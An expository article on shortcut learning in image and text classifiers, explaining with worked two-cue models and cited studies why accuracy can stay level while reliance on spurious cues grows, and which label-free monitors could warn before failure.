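# Stable accuracy, growing reliance on shortcuts, and whether any monitor warns before a model fails

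## What a shortcut, a shift and a warning are

A classifier is a machine learning program that assigns each input to a category. It learns from examples that already carry the correct category, called the label. The usual measure of its quality is accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. Accuracy doesn't measure why the answers are right, so a model can stay accurate for a long time while relying on patterns that later stop predicting the correct category.

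*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. If such a model were in daily use, its monthly accuracy would stay steady as long as the tokens kept matching the hospitals with many pneumonia patients. It would drop if one hospital replaced its tokens or sent its pneumonia patients to another site. The accuracy figures from before the drop would not distinguish this model from one that relies on signs of pneumonia in the lungs.

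The question about monitors is whether some other measurement could have separated them, and how long before the drop. A monitor is a quantity computed during training or use that triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

### Shortcuts, core features and reliance

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the term shortcut learning for models whose decision rules score well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when position no longer predicted the class. It could also have solved the task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set from the same source as the training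 data cannot show which of these rules a model has learned.

Such a cue is now commonly called a shortcut. It matches the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is about, and it may stop matching. The core feature is the evidence that should decide the answer. In the toy example, position is the shortcut and shape is the core feature. Much of the literature uses the term spurious correlations instead. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a recent survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes these as links between labels and non-essential features such as background or texture, links that tend to change when real-world data shift.

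Which cue counts as core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, illustrates this with photographs of land birds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is a shortcut when the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but it is the core cue when the task is to classify by habitat, and the bird's features are then the distraction. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those created by careless data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

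*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack an agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a clear candidate. It splits the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, with y as the target. During training, s adds information about y beyond what c provides, so P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c). During deployment, the two are equal. This definition fits cases where the core evidence is noisy, as lung shadows are. It does not fit the stars and moons example, where the network learned position even though shape alone determines the label and position adds no information. The looser definition, a cue that matches the label now but may not later, covers both cases.

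The presence of a shortcut in the data also does not prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label from those a trained model exploits, which may be far fewer. Reliance is how much a model's answer depends on a given cue.

One way to measure reliance is to use conflict cases, which are inputs where the shortcut and the core feature point to different labels. The best-known experiment of this kind, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), showed people and image networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and the network VGG-16 chose it 17.2% of the time.

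Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that when shape and texture conflict in a picture, one cue can win because it is more salient, and that the texture in those pictures also filled the background. They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary pictures. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture, and 28% after they scrambled local shape. This difference is evidence of reliance on shape only if the two operations did equal damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, measured damage by estimating how much each operation blurs the boundaries between categories. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when texture was removed.

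A figure for reliance means little without the test that produced it. Reliance is easier to measure when there is one shortcut, one core feature and two possible labels. Every answer to a conflict case, where the two cues point to different labels, then follows one cue or the other, and the share that follows the shortcut is a usable measure of which cue has more influence. This share does not measure the accuracy that would remain if the shortcut were missing from ordinary inputs. Overall accuracy can stay level as the share rises because conflict cases are rare while the shortcut still matches the label well.

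### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. It can take at least three forms, each of which can harm a shortcut-dependent model in a different way.

The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients grow older, while the disease looks the same on every kind of scan. The label rates may change, as when an influenza season doubles the share of scans that show pneumonia. Or the link between cue and label may change, so that the token no longer goes with pneumonia although the disease looks the same as before. Monitoring papers tend to call this last kind concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The name fits awkwardly here, because a radiologist who reads the lungs would notice no change in that relation.

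The link between a shortcut and a label can break without changing simple statistics. Suppose 50 of 100 scans contain a token, 50 show pneumonia, and 45 have both. A model that answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds a token is right on 90 scans. In a later set of 100 scans, 50 still contain a token and 50 still show pneumonia, but only 25 have both. The model is now right on 50. The share of scans with tokens, the rate of pneumonia and the rate at which the model predicts pneumonia are all unchanged. Detecting the change would require either correct labels or a test of how often tokens and lung findings occur together.

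This matters because correct labels are often missing when a model is in use. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, report that engineers then use drift in the inputs and predictions as proxies for performance. (They call drift in predictions "label drift", although predictions and true labels can change separately.) In the example, checking one variable at a time would have shown no drift in either the inputs or the predictions.

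### Frozen models and models still in training

The phrase "the model increasingly relies on a shortcut" can describe two quite different processes.

A frozen model's weights, the numbers that training sets, no longer change, so it always computes the same answer for the same scan. Its reliance can still change, because reliance depends on the inputs as well as on the model. If a frozen X-ray classifier adds up evidence from lung shadows and from tokens, and a new scanner makes the shadows fainter, the tokens will decide more of the answers. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) studies a case of this sort in classifiers of graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. The model can recognise a category from either of two substructures. When the first erodes, the model relies on the second, and its answers remain correct until the second erodes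 too.

When a model is still in training, or its owners update it in service, its weights change and can come to depend on the shortcut even if the inputs stay the same. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks on images of digits with a coloured pixel that revealed the label. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel moved together at first, and a lasting gap opened only later.

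While a model is training, a monitor can track its loss, gradients and weight changes at each step, but once the model is frozen, only its inputs, internal activations and outputs are available. Lead times from the two settings can't be compared directly, because time is measured in training steps in the first and in batches or months of incoming data in the second. A model that its owners retrain every quarter alternates between the two settings, since it is frozen between updates.

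### The families of monitors

Accuracy and loss are the most direct monitors. Loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and it usually also reflects how confident the model was. Both measures require correct labels, and both can look good as long as the shortcut works.

Predictive uncertainty is how uncertain a prediction is according to the model's own output. It appears as low confidence, high entropy (probability spread over many answers), or disagreement between several models. It is useful only if it stays calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is correct. A model that relies on a clear token may assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis.

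Drift detectors are statistical tests of whether recent inputs, internal representations or outputs differ from a reference sample. They are useful because they need no labels, but a difference from the reference sample does not reliably indicate harm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that for a robot an unusual observation may be harmless, while a familiar one may precede a failure.

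Attributions score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's answer. A monitor built on them raises an alarm when the scores move from one part of the input to another. This measures reliance more directly than detecting changes in the input alone, but how directly depends on whether the scores reflect what the model computes.

Some monitors read a network's internal activations, usually with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer and estimates, for example, whether a failure is near. Training such a probe to predict failure requires labelled examples of failure. Even if a probe can decode some information from a layer, the model may not use that information.

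Behavioural probes change or remove part of an input and check whether the model's answer changes. A related test gives the model only a part of the input that should not be enough to answer from. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, applies this test by classifying articles from their metadata alone, and treats success as a sign that the benchmark deserves scrutiny. These probes come closest to measuring reliance directly, but someone has to suspect a cue before testing for it.

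### What a claim of early warning must state

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) distinguish between classifying a finished output, detecting a failure under way, and warning before a failure begins. An alarm that sounds during a failure may be useful, but it is not a warning. To assess a claim of warning, a reader needs a harm event defined beforehand, a lead time, a false-alarm rate on harmless changes, and a test on data not used to set the threshold.

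The harm event is the failure a monitor should warn of before it happens, such as accuracy falling below a set level. If the researcher chooses the event after looking at the alarms, almost any alarm can be made to look early. The event should also exclude brief dips, so Monin counts a gap in accuracy only if it persists through most of the next 90 training steps. Szandala and Raczkowski instead use the rate at which a set of candidate answers contains the true one. They note that this rate can fall before accuracy does, because confidence erodes before the top answer changes. The same alarm would then give less warning of their event than of a drop in accuracy.

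Lead time is the time of the harm event minus the time of the alarm. If it is zero or negative, the alarm came with the failure or after it. Averaging lead time over only the runs with an alarm can make a monitor that misses most failures look good, so the average should be reported with the share of failures that had any alarm. An alarm that fires at random in a long run will often precede a failure near the end, so De Negri and colleagues compare every monitor with random alarms.

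A false alarm is an alarm that no harm event follows. The false alarm rate should be measured on data with harmless changes, not just on unchanged data, because a drift detector that fires at every novelty will raise no alarms on unchanged data and will also fire early before every gradual failure. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) counts alarms in runs that later turn dangerous as early warnings and separates them from alarms in runs that stay benign. That is reasonable, but without a limit on how long an alarm remains valid, every alarm on a model that eventually fails counts as a success.

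The last requirement is that the threshold be tuned on different runs from those that supply the results, because otherwise it will look better than it is. Each run has to be used entirely for tuning or entirely for testing, since readings from adjacent moments of one run are so alike.

De Negri and colleagues show what happens when an evaluation skips these steps. They studied three language models that sometimes fall into repetition and continue until they hit the length limit, which is not a shortcut failure. Monitors are commonly evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a monitor's score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A rule that only checks whether a response has reached the length limit gets an almost perfect AUROC, but it can never warn because it fires when the response is over. The researchers then set each threshold on validation data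 so that at most 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm, and tested on other prompts. In two of the models, the median first alarm from their linear probes came 137 to 232 tokens (word fragments) before the repetition began, but in the third it came afterward.

### How far a model would fall, and when

Exposure is how far accuracy would fall if the shortcut stopped matching the correct label. A hospital can estimate it today by masking the tokens on a sample of labelled scans and running the classifier again. An estimated fall of, for example, 30 percentage points may be reason enough not to use the model, but the hospital can't tell from it when accuracy would fall.

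The date on which a frozen model fails depends on events outside the model. If two hospitals use the same classifier with the same exposure, it can fail years apart at the two sites, or never fail at one of them, depending on what each hospital does with its tokens. When a model is still in training, its weights are also changing. Even then, Monin argues, finding that the model has begun to use a shortcut does not determine when a lasting gap in performance will appear.

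The two questions are related in one way. Szandala and Raczkowski check before deployment whether a model still answers correctly without the evidence that will erode first. If it does, there can be a period when the model has changed what it relies on but still answers well, so a monitor could warn before it fails. The faster the drift, the shorter this period. If a hospital replaces all its tokens overnight, there is no such period, and only the people who ordered the new tokens could give warning.

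## How accuracy stays level while reliance on a shortcut grows

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how a classifier can shift from the core feature to a shortcut while its accuracy holds steady or rises. The model reuses the chest X-ray example, with the shadows in the lungs as the core feature and the metal token as the shortcut.

### Two cues and one number for reliance

Half of the scans show pneumonia. The shadows point to the correct label with probability a, and the token points to it with probability q. The two cues err independently given the label, so a scan with misleading shadows is no more likely to have a misleading token. The classifier gives the cues' shared answer when they agree, and follows the token with probability r when they conflict. Its reliance on the shortcut is r.

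| Shadows | Token | Share of scans | Classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | aq | always |
| correct | wrong | a(1 − q) | with probability 1 − r |
| wrong | correct | (1 − a)q | with probability r |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − q) | never |

Accuracy is the sum of each share times the chance of a right answer: aq + (1 − r)a(1 − q) + r(1 − a)q. The terms that contain the product aq cancel, which leaves

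accuracy = (1 − r)a + rq.

Accuracy is therefore an average of the two cues' accuracies, weighted by r. If both cues are right 90% of the time, accuracy is 90% for every value of r. The classifier could shift from using only the lungs to using only the tokens, and its monthly accuracy would vary only by chance.

If the token is the better cue, growing reliance on it raises accuracy. With a = 0.90 and q = 0.95, a classifier with r = 0.1 scores 0.905 and one with r = 0.9 scores 0.945. A hospital choosing between them by accuracy would take the second. If the tokens then stop predicting the diagnosis and q falls to 0.5, the first classifier scores 0.86 and the second scores 0.54.

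The formula also applies to a frozen classifier when a new scanner makes the shadows fainter. Suppose a falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and r rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If q stays at 0.95, accuracy falls only from 0.95 to 0.935, because the tokens make up for nearly all of the loss from the weaker core evidence.

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses the same two-cue set-up and derives when training produces a classifier that follows the shortcut. The result concerns logistic regression, which adds up weighted cues and turns the sum into a probability, with a penalty on large weights. Such a classifier follows the shortcut in every conflict case as soon as q exceeds a in the training data. Its r is then 1. (Values in between, such as 0.9, fit classifiers for which the strength of each cue varies from scan to scan.)

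Crossing that threshold does not necessarily make a model fail. Using the shortcut rule instead of a rule based only on the core feature lowers accuracy by a minus the new value of q, and this difference can be negative. In one of Li's simulations, the core feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time during training. On later data where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the shortcut rule still does better than the core rule. On data where the shortcut is right 35% of the time, the shortcut rule does worse than guessing, and no measurement on the training data can tell these two cases apart in advance.

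### Loss, confidence and input statistics

Like accuracy, loss doesn't show how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, averaged over examples. With a = 0.90 and q = 0.95, a calibrated classifier that uses only the shadows has a loss of 0.325. One that uses only the token has a loss of 0.199, and one that combines both cues optimally has a loss of 0.119. Training lowers the loss, so here it moves the classifier towards the token, and the loss curve looks like ordinary progress. When q falls to 0.5, the loss of the token-only classifier rises to 1.52, but the hospital can't measure this rise without correct labels.

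Confidence is attractive as a monitor because it needs no labels. The token-only classifier learned that tokens predict the correct label 95% of the time, so it is 95% confident on every scan. After q falls to 0.5, it is still 95% confident but is right on only half of the scans. Its confidence depends only on the scan, and a scan with a token looks the same whether or not tokens still go with pneumonia.

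A classifier that combines both cues does better. The shadows give odds of 9 to 1 for their answer, and the token gives odds of 19 to 1. When they agree, the odds multiply to 171 to 1, or 99.4% confidence. When they conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the token's answer, or 68% confidence. The classifier therefore follows the token in every conflict case, as Li's threshold implies, and the shadows affect only its confidence. When q falls from 0.95 to 0.5, conflict cases rise from 14% to 50% of scans, so mean confidence falls from 95% to about 84%. A hospital that used mean confidence to estimate accuracy would expect accuracy to fall by 11 percentage points, when it would actually fall by 45.

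| Quantity | q = 0.95 | q = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of either classifier | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Mean confidence, token only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean confidence, both cues | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Scans whose shadows point to pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scans whose token points to pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Pneumonia" answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scans on which shadows and token agree | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Apart from the combined classifier's confidence, the only quantity that changes and can be measured without labels is how often the two cues agree, which equals aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). To track it, the hospital needs a way to read the shadows and the tokens separately. Agreement also depends on the scans, not the classifier, so it would fall by just as much if the classifier had never used the tokens, causing a false alarm.

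In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. The digits were red or green, and colour matched the label in 90% of the images in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. A network with standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while one trained on grey images reached 73.0%. If the first network could classify by shape as well as the grey one, the accuracy formula implies that it followed colour in about 78% of conflict cases.

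The researchers also erased the digits and left only the colour. The network classified 9.4% of these images correctly, and the entropy of its answers was 0.00, which means full confidence. A monitor that flags uncertain answers would have had nothing to flag. They also trained a network with a modified loss that penalises large output scores. This network had learned to rely on colour too, but its entropy on the same images was 0.41, and it reached 68.4% accuracy on the coloured test digits. How far confidence can be trusted when the data change therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

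### Rare conflict cases in an average

In the examples so far, accuracy stayed level because the shortcut predicted the label as well as the core feature did. Accuracy can also stay level because few cases would reveal a change in what the model relies on.

Suppose conflict cases are 5% of the data. Between two evaluations, accuracy on them falls from 80% to 30%, while accuracy on all other cases rises from 97% to 99%. Overall accuracy falls only from 96.2% to 95.6%. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 96% is about 0.6 percentage points, so the decline is no larger than sampling noise. A hospital would need roughly 9,000 labelled cases at each evaluation for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors.

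If conflict cases later become half of the data, the newer model scores 64.5%, whereas the older one would have scored 88.5%. The 1,000 test cases already contained evidence of this decline. Fifty of them were conflict cases, and the number the model got right fell from about 40 to about 15, a drop too large to be noise. But the hospital can only pick out those 50 cases if it already suspects the tokens.

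Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Most blond people in the photographs are women, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on its worst group. Training with the modified loss raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. Anyone choosing between the two networks by average accuracy would have picked the one that relied on gender.

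*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares training algorithms on a synthetic task with three kinds of example, each with its own rule. The rarest kind made up 10% of the data. Muon, a recent algorithm, beat the older stochastic gradient descent with momentum by about 1 percentage point overall and by about 12 on the rarest kind. This compares two networks rather than one network over time, but overall accuracy averages across the kinds of example in the same way.

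In the extreme case the test set contains no revealing examples at all. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a small artificial pattern to a few training images of one category and left the ordinary test images alone. Across all the networks they trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3%. They then added the pattern to test images from the other categories. Accuracy on these began to drop further once 10 to 100 of the 50,000 training images carried the pattern. (Some patterns lowered accuracy even in networks that had never met them, so part of the damage came from the disturbance to the image and not from a learned link.)

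### Why training favours the shortcut

The worked model takes r as given. During training, r results from how the loss changes the weights, and cross-entropy favours whichever cue the network learns first.

Each training example pushes the weights towards its correct label with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that label. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every scan, so all scans push about equally hard. Shadows and tokens both match the label most of the time, so the weights on both begin to grow. The weight on the token grows faster if the token is brighter than the shadow, simpler to compute, or matches the label more often.

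Suppose the network soon answers from the token alone, with 95% confidence. Out of 1,000 scans, the 950 on which the token is right now push with a force of 0.05 each, and the 50 on which it is wrong push with a force of 0.95 each. The average force has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095. The push on the weight of the shadows equals the average force times the margin by which the shadows are right more often than wrong (0.90 − 0.10), so it has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.08. The shadows are as informative as before, but the network now learns them at about a fifth of the original speed.

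The next stage of training depends on the 50 scans that the token gets wrong. The network can fit them by learning the shadows or, if it is large, by memorising incidental details such as a fold in a gown. As it memorises these details, the scans' influence on training also falls to zero, leaving almost nothing from which it can learn about lungs.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient is the direction and size of the push on the weights. In the paper's demonstration, every dog picture was brightened and every cat picture darkened, and the network then classified by brightness alone. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined the term exactly, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features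 of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network, whose output is close to a linear function of its weights.

Newer theory supports the view that networks learn shortcuts first, but not always that shortcuts dominate in the end. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in a similar simplified setting, that a network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature early in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* explains this early advantage by showing that networks first learn the features that explain the most variance. In its analysis, computing each update from the whole dataset eventually favours shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches, the usual practice, favours core features.

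A perfect core feature lets the network reach zero loss without the shortcut, but it doesn't always reduce reliance on the shortcut. It does in Li's model, where if a = 1, the regression gives the shortcut some weight, but less than the core feature, and makes no errors however the shortcut changes. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found the opposite with a model almost as simple. Their linear classifier had 300 inputs: a perfect core feature, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times larger in scale, and 298 inputs of random noise.

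They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It reached 100% accuracy in training, with a loss of about one billionth, but scored below 40% on the test even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where the shortcut was wrong. These two figures imply that it would have scored about 84% on new data like the training data.

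Puli and colleagues explain the reliance on the shortcut by where training ends as well as how fast it proceeds. Once a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves it towards the solution that achieves a fixed margin on every example with the smallest possible weights. A tiny weight on the oversized shortcut gives a large margin on most examples, and small weights on the many noise inputs can fit the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Together, these weights are smaller overall than the weight that the perfect core feature would need. Li's model has neither an oversized shortcut nor noise inputs to memorise with, which probably explains the different result.

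Memorisation is thus a large part of the problem, and Zhang and Liu tested it directly. Their task with a rare kind of example also contained a shortcut and thousands of irrelevant inputs. They fixed the weights on the background inputs at their random starting values, so that the inputs still entered the network but training could not adapt to them. Accuracy on the rare kind rose from between 55.6% and 67.6%, depending on the training algorithm, to between 84.4% and 88.6%. The rule and its frequency were the same as before. (The researchers chose learning rates and stopping points separately for each condition, so the gain is not purely the effect of fixing the weights.)

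Starvation can also be temporary. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial tasks with an endless supply of new examples, so there was nothing to memorise. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or matched the label more often, and the delay rose sharply once that match passed a certain strength. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With limited data, the same delay came with worse final performance.

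Examples that contradict the shortcut make recovery possible. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured their influence in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks had to decide whether the sum of five integers was odd or even, and the shortcut was to use only whether the largest one was odd or even. When the shortcut was right on 90% of training examples, the examples it got wrong produced about 9 times as much gradient as the others in a one-layer network and about 17 times as much in a two-layer network. The argument about forces above predicts a ratio of 9 for a calibrated network that uses only the shortcut.

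None of the 30 one-layer networks with a single attention head (a component that selects which inputs to combine) learned the true rule at this setting. Of the 30 two-layer networks with two heads, 23 at some point got every example that contradicted the shortcut right. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 reached that point, but 15 of them later fell back to near-total dependence on the shortcut. A network that passes a test for shortcuts during training may fail the same test later. Chou and Hoang say their account of the mechanism is consistent with these measurements and leave direct interventions to future work.

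### Core features that remain in the network

A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the core feature properly too, although starvation suggests otherwise. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Accuracy was 73.8% for the worst combination of bird and background, but the same network scored 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on pictures where the background matched the bird scored 38.4% on its worst combination and 94% on grey backgrounds. These networks could recognise the birds, but the background outweighed the bird when both were present.

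These networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they were trained on birds, so they may have already learned the core features there. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half was a harder picture that determined the label. When the halves always matched in training, the networks got 0% in the worst group because they used only the top half. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations could still recover the label from the bottom half when it was a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, the classifier could recover the label from the photographs too.

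The final layer of a network combines the features that the earlier layers compute, and much of the reliance on shortcuts arises there. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and retrained only the final one, on a small set of images in which the background didn't predict the bird. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure to compare training methods. On the bird pictures, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with a method designed to protect the worst group. After the final layer was retrained, it was 91.1% with standard training and 90% with the protective method. The protective method had mostly changed how the network weighted its features and had hardly improved the features themselves. The results were similar on all the paper's datasets, including chest X-rays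 in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place.

Qiu and colleagues studied why retraining the final layer works. In their networks, separate groups of neurons learned the shortcut and the core feature, and retraining mainly reduced the weights on the shortcut group. The shortcut neurons kept their function even after the network had learned the core feature well.

A core feature can be starved and still survive, because it can be present in the activations yet have too little weight in the answer. How much of it survives depends on the data. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues from theory that standard training learns the core features only if they have much less noise than the shortcut, where noise means the part of the label that a feature cannot predict even in principle. In the worked model, this noise corresponds to 1 − a for the core feature and 1 − q for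 the shortcut, so the example with a = 0.90 and q = 0.95 does not meet the condition. In the bird pictures, by contrast, the bird predicts the label almost perfectly.

Some studies found that last-layer retraining helped even when the new examples contained the same shortcut as the old ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute these gains mainly to a better balance between groups in the retraining data, which the method sometimes introduced indirectly. When the balance was the same as in the original training set, retraining did not improve on standard training. Recovering the core feature therefore requires giving conflict cases more influence, through the choice of examples or at least their weights.

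r depends so heavily on the final layer that two networks with identical earlier layers can have r = 0.1 and r = 0.9. A linear probe on the earlier layers would give the same result for both.

### Why the failure is abrupt

Subtracting the accuracy formula after a shift from the formula before it gives

loss of accuracy = r × (fall in q),

as long as a and r stay the same. When q falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the classifier with r = 0.1 loses 4.5 percentage points and the classifier with r = 0.9 loses 40.5. The suddenness comes entirely from q. If a hospital replaces its tokens over a weekend, q falls over a weekend and accuracy falls with it. Nothing inside a frozen classifier has to build up or wear out first, which is why its earlier record contains no trace of the coming failure.

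If q falls slowly, accuracy falls slowly, and a monitor has some time to warn. Suppose q drops by 0.05 a month and the harm event is accuracy below 80%. The classifier with r = 0.9 starts at 94.5%, loses 4.5 points a month and falls below 80% in the fourth month. Agreement between shadows and tokens starts at 86% and falls by 4 points a month. With 1,000 scans a month, an alarm set two standard errors below 86% would probably go off in the first month, giving a lead time of three months. It would also go off by chance in about 2% of months when nothing had changed. For the classifier with r = 0.1, whose accuracy never falls below 86%, the same alarm would be false.

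A rise in r can come long before any fall in q. While the two cues are about equally good, the rise does not show up in accuracy, but a behavioural probe that removes the tokens from some scans would detect it.

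## Tests on new data that still reward the shortcut

A hospital that doubts its classifier can test it on labelled scans from another hospital. Robustness researchers run similar tests, and many treat a good score on unfamiliar data as evidence that a model has learned the core feature. That inference holds only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. If metal tokens are also correlated with pneumonia at the second hospital, a classifier that relies on them will still score well.

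### Accuracy on the line

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that deals with data from sources absent from training. Each source, such as one hospital, one wildlife camera or one style of drawing, is called a domain. In a domain generalisation benchmark, researchers train models on some domains and test them on another. Below, "familiar data" means new examples from the training domains, and "shifted data" means examples from the test domain.

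*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods on DomainBed, a testbed with seven such datasets. Ordinary training, which only minimises the average loss over the training examples, matched the best specialised methods once the researchers implemented it carefully. This was puzzling because ordinary training picks up any cue that lowers the loss, including shortcuts.

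A second finding seemed to resolve the puzzle. When researchers test many models on both kinds of data, the models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data too. Miller and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, restate the definition. A group of models shows the pattern if one constant b fits every model to within a small error ε:

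|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − b × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. When b is positive, the models lie close to a rising line.

A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern, since it raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on shifted data. Many researchers therefore took the rising line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice. If they were right, a developer could choose the model with the best familiar accuracy.

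### When a shifted test penalises a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute both findings to the choice of test data. If the shortcuts in the training data still work in the test domain, a model that uses every available cue does best, and ordinary training produces such models. The researchers call such a benchmark misspecified because it cannot measure robustness to shortcuts. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and report that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

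An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states one such condition in words. The link between the shortcut and the label must reverse in the shifted data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

The two-cue model shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose several classifiers are equally good at reading the shadows, with accuracy a, and differ only in their reliance r. If the token is right with probability q′ on shifted scans, the accuracy formula gives

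shifted accuracy = a + r(q′ − a).

Relying more on the token raises the shifted score whenever q′ is greater than a. A test penalises this reliance only if the token has become a worse predictor than the shadows. With a = 0.90 and q = 0.95, the classifiers from the earlier example score as follows.

| Data | Token is right | Accuracy at r = 0.1 | Accuracy at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
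| Shifted, mild | 93% | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| Shifted, at the threshold | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Shifted, severe | 50% | 86.0% | 54.0% |

In the mild case, the data have shifted and the shortcut is less reliable, but the classifier that follows it still scores higher on the test. A developer who used this test to choose the more robust classifier would choose the wrong one.

In this model, the line can also rise when the classifiers on it have failed, because they differ in how well they read the shadows as well as in how much they rely on the token. Two classifiers with r = 0.9, one with a = 0.80 and the other with a = 0.95, score 93.5% and 95.0% on familiar scans. When q′ is 0.5, they score 53.0% and 54.5%. The second classifier is still more accurate, although both have failed. Under a severe shift, accuracy on the line therefore disappears in this model only if the classifiers differ mainly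 in how much they rely on the token. A developer needs to check how far the line has dropped as well as whether it rises.

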